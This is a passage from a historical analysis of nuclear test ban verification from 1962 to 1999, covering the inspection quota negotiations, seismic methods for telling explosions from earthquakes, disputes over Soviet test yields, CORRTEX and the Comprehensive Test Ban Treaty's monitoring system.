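The same difficulty affected the number of inspections. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. Inspecting 30 percent of those, as the United States had proposed in 1960, would take three to five visits a year, close to the earlier Soviet offer of three. But without a magnitude limit, inspectors would also have to consider smaller events. If the same share of earthquakes stayed unidentified down to magnitude 4.0, there would be about 43 to 64 unidentified events a year, and inspecting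 30 percent of them would take 13 to 19 visits. The number of inspections therefore depended as much on the smallest explosion negotiators wanted to catch as on the new data.

On 27 August the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. One would ban all tests, with equal quotas of inspections for the three powers and an international scientific commission to oversee the monitoring. The draft did not specify the quota, but the Western delegates said it would be lower than before. The other treaty would ban tests everywhere except underground and require no inspections. James Goodby, who drafted much of the limited treaty, recalls concluding early that year that a total ban was unlikely, in interviews published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories. The Soviet Union rejected both drafts, the first because of the inspections and the second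 because it allowed underground tests.

### Inspection quotas and sealed stations

In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists made a new proposal at a Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. They suggested automatic seismic stations in sealed cases, which journalists and diplomats called "black boxes". No foreign staff would have to live at the site, because the host country would not operate the instruments and the seal would reveal tampering.

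Soviet officials hoped these stations would make inspections unnecessary. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought they would not, because scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes. A sealed station could provide better recordings of a suspicious event, but it could not collect radioactive material from the site.

After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, both governments wanted an agreement more urgently. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year, which he believed Dean had offered. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the misunderstanding to two informal conversations between Dean and a Soviet diplomat, held without an interpreter. The diplomat understood Dean to have said two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes, and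 his aide confirmed this. The reference to two may have caused the confusion, but no source settles the matter.

Talks in January 1963 did not close the gap. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the Americans had cut their quota in half and that this proved the original number had no foundation. That inference is too strong, because new earthquake data gave the Americans a reason to lower the quota. But the data did not determine a particular number, and the American figures also reflected what officials thought the Senate would accept.

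Goodby recalls that the American negotiators tried to discuss what an inspection would involve before settling how many to allow. If inspectors could go wherever they needed and use the instruments they wanted, the United States might accept fewer inspections, perhaps five. The Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the details and stayed at three. That March, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the American demand had fallen to seven.

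As a rough calculation, suppose that 50 events a year remained unidentified and inspectors chose among them at random. A secret test would have a 6 percent chance of a visit with three inspections a year and a 14 percent chance with seven. If a country carried out one secret test a year for five years, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of the test sites would be about 27 percent with three inspections a year and 53 percent with seven. Inspectors would probably do better than chance by using satellite photographs and other intelligence, but a visit might find nothing. The difference between three and seven was large enough to matter, but either side could have traded visits for better access if it had wanted to.

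The numbers for inspections and stations are easy to confuse, because in early 1963 the two sides stood at seven and three on both.

| Period | Inspections a year in the USSR: US demand | Inspections a year in the USSR: Soviet offer | Stations in the USSR: US demand | Stations in the USSR: Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to mid-1961 | 20 | 3, after first naming no number | 21, later 19 | 15 |
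| Mid-1962 | 12 to 20 | None | 19 | None with foreign staff |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 10, with Soviet staff | 3 sealed stations |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 | 7 sealed stations | 3 sealed stations |

Negotiators made more progress on the stations. Goodby took a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission and marked where the United States wanted stations, and the Soviet side did the same for American territory. The two governments also exchanged measurements of background noise at possible sites.

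The American government made its terms on inspections easier to meet, reducing the number it demanded by almost two thirds in three years. It did ask more of the monitoring system when it dropped the magnitude limit, but it dropped the limit partly to meet the Soviet demand for a total ban. The Soviet offers followed the seismic evidence even less closely. Moscow accepted three inspections, withdrew the offer, renewed it and withdrew it again, justifying both withdrawals by saying that foreign inspectors might be spies.

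### The treaty that left out underground tests

In March 1963 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on verification. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist whose pessimistic estimate had shaken the talks in 1959, testified that the proposed system would detect most explosions of 1 kt or more in granite, but that the threshold rose to between 2 and 6 kt in tuff and to 20 kt in alluvium. He also said that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. No nuclear experiment had yet measured the effect. When the Sterling nuclear test did so three years later, the factor was 72.

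Opposition in Congress made it doubtful that the Senate would approve a total ban, even if the negotiators agreed on how many inspections to allow. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and Kennedy wanted more than the minimum. Edward Teller had already told Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to a pause in testing without policing.

On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and for the first time he did not also demand a halt to underground tests. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to seek a total ban and settle for a limited one. When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections. The Americans had brought the seismologist Frank Press, but their hosts told them that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or otherwise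 unavailable.

The negotiators turned to the limited draft of August 1962 and finished within ten days. They initialled the treaty on 25 July 1963, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Its five short articles include no monitoring provisions, because each side trusted its own national technical means to detect tests in the environments the treaty covers.

The American military chiefs supported ratification on four conditions. The government had to continue extensive underground testing, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improve its ability to detect violations. Kennedy agreed. Teller opposed the treaty anyway, arguing that the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of weapons. Few people thought the limited ban would be hard to verify, so his opposition suggests that better monitoring alone would not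 have persuaded him to support a total ban.

On 23 September the Senate rejected, 76 to 16, a proposal to delay the treaty until it included adequate on-site inspections, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*. The next day it approved the treaty, 80 to 19. Richards and Zavales give 29 September for the final vote, but the Office of the Historian gives 24 September, which fits the Senate's voting record. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

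### Comparing surface waves with body waves

The best method of telling explosions from earthquakes emerged while the diplomats were finishing this treaty. The Geneva experts had relied on the direction of first motion, but this had proved unreliable because P waves often grow gradually out of the background noise.

Seismologists looked for an alternative in the rest of the recording. Don Leet, who had studied quarry blasts at Harvard, noticed that many recordings of underground nuclear explosions showed a strong P wave and no S wave, a pattern he called the "lonesome P". But other explosions produced visible S waves, so analysts could not depend on it.

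Surface waves proved more useful. An earthquake usually involves a larger area and lasts longer than an explosion of similar body-wave magnitude, so it produces much stronger surface waves with periods of around 20 seconds. Analysts therefore measure two magnitudes for the same event, mb from the P wave and Ms from the surface waves. If Ms is unusually low for a given mb, the event was probably an explosion. Seismologists call this the Ms:mb test.

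In June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks, James Brune and two colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in California and Nevada. When the short-period regional waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Later in the decade, other researchers compared the body-wave magnitude (mb) and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of an underground nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands. Its Ms was 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, meaning surface waves about 160 times larger. In 1967, researchers used this comparison to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions.

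In 1971, Lambert and Alexander tested how well the method worked for small events in Nevada. They plotted Ms against mb for earthquakes and explosions, and the two groups fell along separate lines 0.8 magnitude units apart. On average, an earthquake's surface waves were therefore more than six times as large as those of an explosion with the same mb. The method seemed reliable below mb 4, and the two groups showed no sign of merging at the lower end.

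The test works only for shallow events, though analysts can usually recognise deep earthquakes by their depth. A small explosion may also produce surface waves too weak to rise above the noise. Their absence is then useful evidence only if the stations were quiet enough to have recorded the surface waves of a comparable earthquake. The designers of the standard network therefore shaped the response of its instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events.

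The Berkner Panel had pointed to surface waves in January 1959, but Richards and Zavales find that nearly everyone who discussed identification before the 1963 treaty considered only P waves. The early results might have supported a more hopeful view of monitoring, but in July 1963 the published evidence came mainly from one part of the United States, and nobody had shown that the method would work on small explosions in Central Asia.

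### Whether monitoring reached the standard of 1963

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a comprehensive ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They rely partly on later work by Lynn Sykes and two colleagues, who could identify 90 percent of events of mb 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. The Ms:mb test identified the remaining 10 percent. This would have been enough for the treaty that the United States proposed in 1960, which had a threshold of 4.75, although Richards and Zavales acknowledge that the standard network would have needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia.

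Monitoring had reached the American standard of 1960 by the late 1960s, but the evidence is weaker that it had reached the standard for the total ban Washington was discussing in 1963. By 1963 Washington had dropped the magnitude limit of 4.75, and Richards and Zavales elsewhere give magnitude 4 as the capability it wanted. The standard network could not routinely identify events that small. The Nevada study reached below magnitude 4, but it covered only one region, dates from 1971 and remained unreleased for several years.

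Decoupling also remained a problem. If a cavity weakened the signal of a 10 kt explosion by a factor of 70, the formulas for hard rock give a magnitude of about 3.6 to 3.8. The standard network could not have identified such an event, although nobody has demonstrated that much decoupling at that yield. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 170 control posts planned in 1958, many of them inside the countries under suspicion, would have allowed monitoring down to magnitude 3.

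## Yield limits and the accusations of Soviet cheating, 1974 to 1990

On 3 July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It let both countries continue testing underground, but only up to 150 kt, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world easily detect and identify an explosion of that size, so the old disputes over small earthquakes and muffled tests mattered much less. Seismologists now had to estimate the yield of a known test accurately enough to tell 150 kt from, say, 250 kt.

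Verification had little influence on the choice of limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt, and Kissinger raised the American offer. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from abroad. The 150 kt limit interfered least with American weapons development. It also removed a Soviet advantage, because the Soviet Union could test up to about three megatons at a remote Arctic site, while large underground explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas.

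The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave negotiators time to finish the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, a companion agreement on explosions for excavation and other engineering. In the meantime the United States tested warheads with yields several times the limit, and American officials assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

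The treaty contained a partial remedy for poor measurements. After ratification, each country would give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, so that seismologists could work out how magnitude and yield were related there. But President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a total ban, and in the 1980s senators hesitated to approve it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The exchange did not take place until June 1988, so the United States went twelve years without data that ratification would have supplied. Suspicious officials had one good reason to discount this data, since the treaty gave them no way to check the yields that the Soviet Union reported.

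### The bias between Nevada and Kazakhstan

American seismologists had derived their conversion from P-wave magnitude to yield from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle, the layer just beneath the crust, is unusually hot under both sites and absorbs much of the energy of the P waves passing through it. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves efficiently, so an explosion there registers a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference bias.

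The Americans had first seen evidence of such differences in the Gnome test of 1961. More direct evidence came in 1965, when they exploded an 80 kt device called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kt.

Two formulas that Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, take from earlier research show the size of the problem:

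m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y (Nevada, wet tuff)

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y (Balapan, an area of the Semipalatinsk site)

For a test of exactly 150 kt, log Y is 2.18, and the Balapan formula gives a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kt, so a lawful Soviet test would appear to be about three times the limit. A Soviet test of 44 kt would appear to reach the 150 kt limit.

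This calculation is an illustration, and the official estimates were lower. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the US monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kt as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the Center's scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that it should subtract a bias correction from Soviet magnitudes. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

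*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) put the government's correction at 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. The government kept the constants in its formula secret, but the published Nevada formula gives a rough idea of how much the choice of correction changed the estimated yield of a 150 kt test at Balapan.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150 kt test | Who used or proposed the correction |
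|---|---|---|
| None | 470 kt | Nobody after 1977 |
| 0.2 | 265 kt | US government from 1977 |
| 0.35 | 170 kt | Sykes and colleagues, in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment printed |
| 0.45 | 130 kt | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk |

An error of 0.1 in the correction changes the yield by about a third. The reviewers' caution made sense for intelligence officers who wanted to know the largest yield a Soviet test might have had. But the US government went on to use their estimate to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating, even though a deliberately high estimate is poor evidence for such a charge.

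### The charge of "likely" violations

Critics of the treaty treated the Soviet violations as established. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that these breaches and the lack of verification guarantees showed the danger of signing agreements before securing "ironclad" terms. The Reagan administration was slightly more careful, finding in reports to Congress from 1985 to 1987 that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the 150 kt limit.

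The accusers had two arguments. The first was that the larger Soviet tests had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt. The bias explains this difference. The second was that the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. If Soviet testers had at first gone right up to 150 kt, they must later have exceeded it.

That inference assumes that the early tests were at the limit, which nobody had shown. The Balapan formula gives only about 63 kt for magnitude 5.8. The Office of Technology Assessment reported another possible explanation, that the Soviet Union had moved its high-yield testing from Novaya Zemlya to Semipalatinsk. But the formula gives about 215 kt for magnitude 6.2, so the largest tests needed a closer look.

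Seismologists could check yields estimated from P waves against surface waves, which largely avoid the hot mantle under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both. Without a correction for bias, the P waves gave yields three to four times higher than the surface waves. A correction of 0.2 magnitude units left a clear gap, but the two agreed with a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The arrival times of P waves at a Soviet station in Semipalatinsk also gave a correction of 0.45. Some seismologists had worried that explosions there released strain stored in the rock, which would distort the surface waves, but Evernden and Marsh found no sign of this in the large tests.

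Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated the five biggest tests at 155 to 195 kt, with an average of about 175. They thought these tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, but that the rock or a small error in the formula could equally explain the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment printed a separate calculation by Lynn Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Their P-wave estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kt and averaged 153, and adding surface waves where they could lowered the average to 150. Sykes and his colleagues used a smaller correction than Evernden and Marsh and still got lower yields, so the choice of formula and stations must also have mattered. Neither analysis supports a charge of testing at two or three times the limit, though small breaches remain possible.

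*The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987) presented recalculated yields, which indicated that the treaty had restrained Soviet warhead development. Even Milo Nordyke, who led treaty verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators in February 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a limit of 150 kt.

### What a "factor of two" meant

American officials described the uncertainty of seismic estimates as a factor of two, meaning that if a country tested many 150 kt devices, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kt, and most would be much closer to 150 than to either end. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might therefore have had a yield as high as 300 kt.

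The statement is literally correct, but it made cheating sound easy. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a 300 kt test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or lower, and the chance that two such tests would both be measured that low is about one in 1,600. The error is also just as likely to make a test look larger, and the tester cannot know in advance whether it will. A constant error, such as a wrong correction for bias, would be more useful to a cheater, but only if it made his tests look smaller, and the American error made Soviet tests look larger.

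A seismic reading slightly above the 150 kt limit could not prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a reading of 180 to 190 kt would be enough to conclude that a violation had probably occurred, so a country might get away with an occasional test somewhat over 150 kt.

The same uncertainty can make a compliant country look guilty. If a country carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kt, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kt or more. Under some estimation methods, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests. William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, nevertheless told Congress in June 1988 that the administration considered Soviet violations likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

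The administration also demanded more accuracy than its predecessors had. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two at 90 percent confidence, which is about 2.5 at the 95 percent level that seismologists later used. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3. Barker argued that secret tests of 300 to 450 kt would be more useful militarily than before, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kt, much smaller than those of 1974. But seismologists did not need a factor of 1.3 to catch tests that large. With a factor of two and a sound correction for bias, they would estimate a 300 kt test at above 190 kt about nine times in ten.

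The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought the new standard was based on the claimed accuracy of one instrument, CORRTEX. The charge of shifting goalposts has support on this point, because the military argument justified some concern about large violations but not the number the administration chose.

### Measuring the shock wave on site

CORRTEX measures an explosion from a few metres away. Before a test, engineers drill a hole parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device, usually about ten metres from it, and lower an electrical cable past the depth of the device. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it where they meet. As the shock wave spreads, that point moves up the cable, and surface equipment records the shrinking length of intact cable every fraction of a millisecond. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster.

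To turn the recording into a yield, analysts at Los Alamos used the formula

R = 6.29 W^(1/3) (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

where R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. One millisecond after a 150 kt explosion, the radius is about 15.1 metres. After a 300 kt explosion it is about 17.1. Because doubling the yield moves the shock wave only two metres further, engineers must know the distance between the cable and the device very precisely. An error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kt.

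The method's great advantage is that the mantle does not affect it, so it removes the bias between test sites. The Reagan administration claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt at Soviet sites, but it had tried the proposed arrangement, with the cable in a separate hole, only four times, all in Nevada.

The yield estimate still depends on the rock and on which part of the recording analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62 kt American test in granite, one part of the recording gave yields from 45 to 175 kt, averaging 110 kt. A narrower part, which analysts chose from experience with similar rock, gave 60 kt. The container around the device can cause larger errors. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes to the other end and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Inspectors would therefore need rock samples, limits on the container's size and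 a chance to examine it.

CORRTEX was intrusive. Foreign specialists would spend about ten weeks at the site before each test, and the cable could pick up an electromagnetic pulse that reveals how the weapon works, unless engineers designed the equipment to ignore it. American weapons laboratories had judged these risks manageable at their own site. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to drill a hole for the cable beforehand. It was therefore useless for verifying a total ban, and van der Vink and Paine believe some American officials welcomed that limitation.

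The Office of Technology Assessment proposed using CORRTEX to measure a few explosions at the Soviet site, then relying on seismology calibrated against those measurements. The measured yields would reveal the bias in the seismic estimates. Seismologists could reduce the remaining random errors by combining estimates from P waves, surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the crust. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two would give about 1.5. In 1988 the Office put the uncertainty factor of existing seismic methods at 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration and at 1.3 with it, the same as for CORRTEX.

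At a congressional hearing that June, administration witnesses called the assessment flawed but gave no technical reasons, and the administration supplied none when the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked for them. The chairman rebuked the witnesses in a foreword to the published transcript. The administration had a sound case for measuring some Soviet explosions independently, but it never showed why it needed to measure every large test that way.

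### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the governments argued, private scientists began collecting data inside the Soviet Union. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. American and Soviet scientists would jointly run the stations and publish the data. Soviet negotiators had resisted foreign staff at monitoring posts for much of the early 1960s, so the agreement was a considerable political change.

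The Soviet Union had halted its testing when the work began, and the stations could not measure yields without explosions of known size. In September 1987 the two sides set off three chemical charges in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues list two of 9 tons, which registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and one of 20 tons, which blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7. Extending the Balapan formula to 9 tons gives 2.9, while the Nevada formula gives 2.3. The comparison is rough because the formulas come from far larger nuclear explosions, but it fits the view that Kazakhstan transmits P waves strongly.

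In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, even though it complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. A group of American universities and the Geological Survey nevertheless began a joint programme with the Soviet Academy in April 1988, and the network later grew towards about 20 stations.

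### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 senior specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories came to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They decided to compare their methods by having both sides measure the yields of two real nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site. The two governments agreed at the Washington summit that December to design such an experiment, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

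The first test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. For the second, the Americans had to fly their equipment to Kazakhstan. Captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* mention 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment, including an 11-ton container for the recording instruments.

The Nevada result embarrassed the sponsors of CORRTEX. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured Kearsarge at about 155 to 163 kt, above the treaty limit of 150 kt. American officials insisted that the true yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt, the planned yield, and joked that an American instrument had registered an American violation. If 140 kt was correct, the CORRTEX reading was 11 to 16 percent too high, well within its claimed uncertainty.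 A reading somewhat over the limit therefore did not prove cheating, either in Nevada or in the Soviet tests that Washington had been calling likely violations.

On 14 September the two countries carried out the second test at Semipalatinsk. The White House said that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library 1988). The claim of effectiveness was reasonable within the stated margin of error, but calling the method nonintrusive is hard to reconcile with the weight of the equipment and the weeks that foreign specialists would have to spend at a weapons site.

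The experiment let each government's specialists measure the yield of an explosion on the other's territory. In 1959 the delegations in Geneva had argued over recordings from one American site, and Soviet scientists could dismiss data they had not helped collect. In 1988 both sides agreed on the procedure beforehand and watched each other carry it out. Outside scientists gained less, because the US government refused to release the yields of the Semipalatinsk test and five earlier Soviet tests, although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to publication.

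Later disclosures supported the seismologists. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests, and Norwegian measurements of Lg waves were available for four of them. The yields estimated from those measurements were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. A re-analysis in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) also found a close match between P-wave magnitudes at Balapan and the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

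### The protocols and the Senate vote

In February 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped the finding of "likely" violations from its annual report to Congress. It wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. It backed away from the accusation without admitting that the earlier estimates had been wrong.

The administration never gave up its objection that seismology was too inaccurate, and it never accepted the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion that calibrated seismic methods would do as well as CORRTEX. It could still support ratification because the Soviet Union agreed to on-site measurement, and negotiators wrote the new procedures into long verification protocols for both treaties.

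On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to ratification. Its resolution endorsed both continued weapons testing and negotiations towards an eventual total ban. The Bush administration, however, wanted experience with the protocols before considering further limits. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors had almost no chance to use the measurement rights their government had spent years demanding.

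## The comprehensive treaty, the 1999 Senate vote and the National Academies reports

The end of Soviet testing became part of a wider halt. In 1992 the US Congress ordered a nine-month pause in American testing, President Bill Clinton later extended it, and a total ban became a serious possibility again. The diplomats of the 1990s had a design for a monitoring network that seismologists had been developing since 1976, whereas the scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 had designed theirs in less than two months, mostly from the records of one underground explosion.

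### The Group of Scientific Experts

As Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025), two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left a meeting of experts in July 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete and that a standing group with a political mandate was needed. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data and the centres to process it. Scientists from more than twenty countries, including both superpowers, took part in the early sessions.

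Telex lines of the time carried about 80 bits a second, so the Group divided the data into two levels. Analysts at each station would measure a few features of every signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude, and telex them to the data centres over the weather services' network. They would send the full recording only on request.

In the Group's first worldwide trial, in 1984, stations exchanged mainly these brief measurements. In the second, in 1991, they also sent full recordings over faster links, and analysts processed them at experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part, and by February 2000 the centre had listed 99,212 events, or about 50 a day.

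For most of this time the Group had no negotiation to support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their talks on a total ban in 1980, and the Geneva conference spent the next decade discussing a ban without negotiating one. Schmalberger's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991) observed that governments could use the verification issue to hide "a lack of political will". The Group's progress supports that view, since the seismologists kept improving their network even when no treaty was being negotiated.

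When negotiations opened in 1994, the delegates could watch a working prototype of the seismic network. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the best developed of the treaty's four technologies and gave the Group much of the credit. He had been its scientific secretary, but the record supports him, because the treaty's seismic network closely resembles the one in the third trial. But the trials recorded mainly natural earthquakes. Like the Geneva experts' calculations in 1958, they showed how well a network handled ordinary events but not how it would perform if a government tried to hide a test.

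### The monitoring system and its inspectors

The treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its International Monitoring System has 321 stations: 170 seismic, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that listen in the oceans. Sixteen laboratories analyse the air samples. Half of the air-sampling stations must also measure noble gases such as xenon, which do not react with rock and so can seep out of an underground test. The planners wanted the noble-gas stations to detect a 1 kt underground explosion that leaked a tenth of its noble gas.

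Negotiators informally aimed to monitor tests down to about 1 kt, but they did not write a detection threshold into the treaty. The actual threshold depends partly on how the data centre chooses to use its stations. The 120 auxiliary seismic stations record continuously, but the centre examines their recordings only after the 50 primary stations have detected something. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that searching all the data continuously would lower the threshold by about 0.25 magnitude units in Europe, Asia and North Africa, and by 0.5 in Iran. For a coupled explosion in hard rock, a reduction of 0.5 units lowers the smallest detectable yield to about a third of its previous value.

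Once the treaty is in force, any member may request an on-site inspection, based on data from the international system or from its national technical means. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council must approve the request. Up to 40 inspectors may then search for aftershocks, disturbed ground, leaking gases and traces of human activity. After 25 days they must report their progress, and they may continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. They need the council's approval to drill, and they must finish within 130 days.

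Drilling into the cavity left by an explosion would give conclusive proof, but inspectors must first find the cavity. In 1960 a witness told Congress that inspectors would need to drill 63 holes to be sure of hitting the radioactive zone of a 1.7 kt explosion within a circle 500 feet (150 metres) in radius. An inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres is nearly 14,000 times as large as that circle. Aftershocks and leaking gas could narrow the search. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), one experiment suggested that xenon-133 from a 1 kt test would become detectable at the surface after about 50 days and argon-37 after about 80. Whether inspectors found anything could therefore depend on whether the council let them stay beyond the first 25 days.

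The inspected state can also limit what inspectors see. It may cover sensitive equipment, restrict access to buildings and limit the inspectors to one flight of at most 12 hours over the area. These rules protect military secrets in every member state, including the United States, but also give a violator ways to obstruct a search.

### Banning every explosion, however small

Members promise not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it tests a weapon. The text does not define "nuclear explosion", but American officials describe the treaty as a zero-yield ban. Clinton first considered a temporary treaty that would allow very small tests, but in 1995 he chose a permanent ban on tests of any size.

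A zero limit avoids arguments like those over the 150 kt limit, because proof of any nuclear explosion is proof of a violation. But it also forbids tests too small for any seismic network to detect. During the 1958 to 1961 moratorium, the United States carried out several dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, many of which released less nuclear energy than a gram of high explosive. A gram of high explosive releases a hundred-millionth of the energy of a 100-ton test. If the usual conversion from yield to magnitude held over such a range, its signal would be eight magnitude units lower.

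On 11 May 1998 more than 60 stations of the international network detected an Indian nuclear test. India announced that it had carried out two more tests on 13 May, each below a kiloton, but regional stations that had clearly recorded the first test detected nothing. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signals on the 13th must have been at least 500 times smaller than those two days earlier. The data set an upper limit on the size of any explosions that day but could not show whether any had taken place.

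Governments also disagreed about what zero yield meant. In 1999 Senator Richard Shelby cited a Russian official who had reportedly said that Russia would continue hydronuclear tests and did not consider them a violation. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, answered that Russia had unambiguously agreed to ban any experiment that reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. In 2007, however, the State Department wrote that the five main nuclear powers had never agreed to use criticality as the dividing line. The treaty's text does not settle the disagreement between Ledogar, who had helped write it, and the 2007 administration, which opposed it.

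The standard for adequate verification of a total ban must therefore be set at a yield above zero. According to an article published by the Federation of American Scientists, the verification specialist Fred Eimer said in 1999 that a presidential directive set the American standard as the ability to identify and attribute "evasively conducted nuclear explosions of about a few kilotons yield" in broad areas of the world. By that standard, the treaty could be verifiable even if small violations escaped detection, but many senators did not accept this.

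### The Senate debate of 1999

Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, and the Senate debated it in October 1999. Senators received classified briefings from government scientists, but the public hearings included no witness whose main expertise was in a monitoring technology. The Congressional Research Service describes the dispute in terms of two thresholds, the smallest test that monitoring could detect and the smallest test that had military value. Opponents thought the detection threshold was high and the military threshold very low, while supporters thought the opposite.

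Six former Secretaries of Defense opposed the treaty in a letter to the Senate majority leader. One was James Schlesinger, who in 1974 had insisted on a limit of at least 150 kt. The six wrote that tests below a kiloton "can both go undetected and be militarily useful to the testing state". Senator Jon Kyl, speaking against ratification, said their words framed the issue well, according to the Congressional Record.

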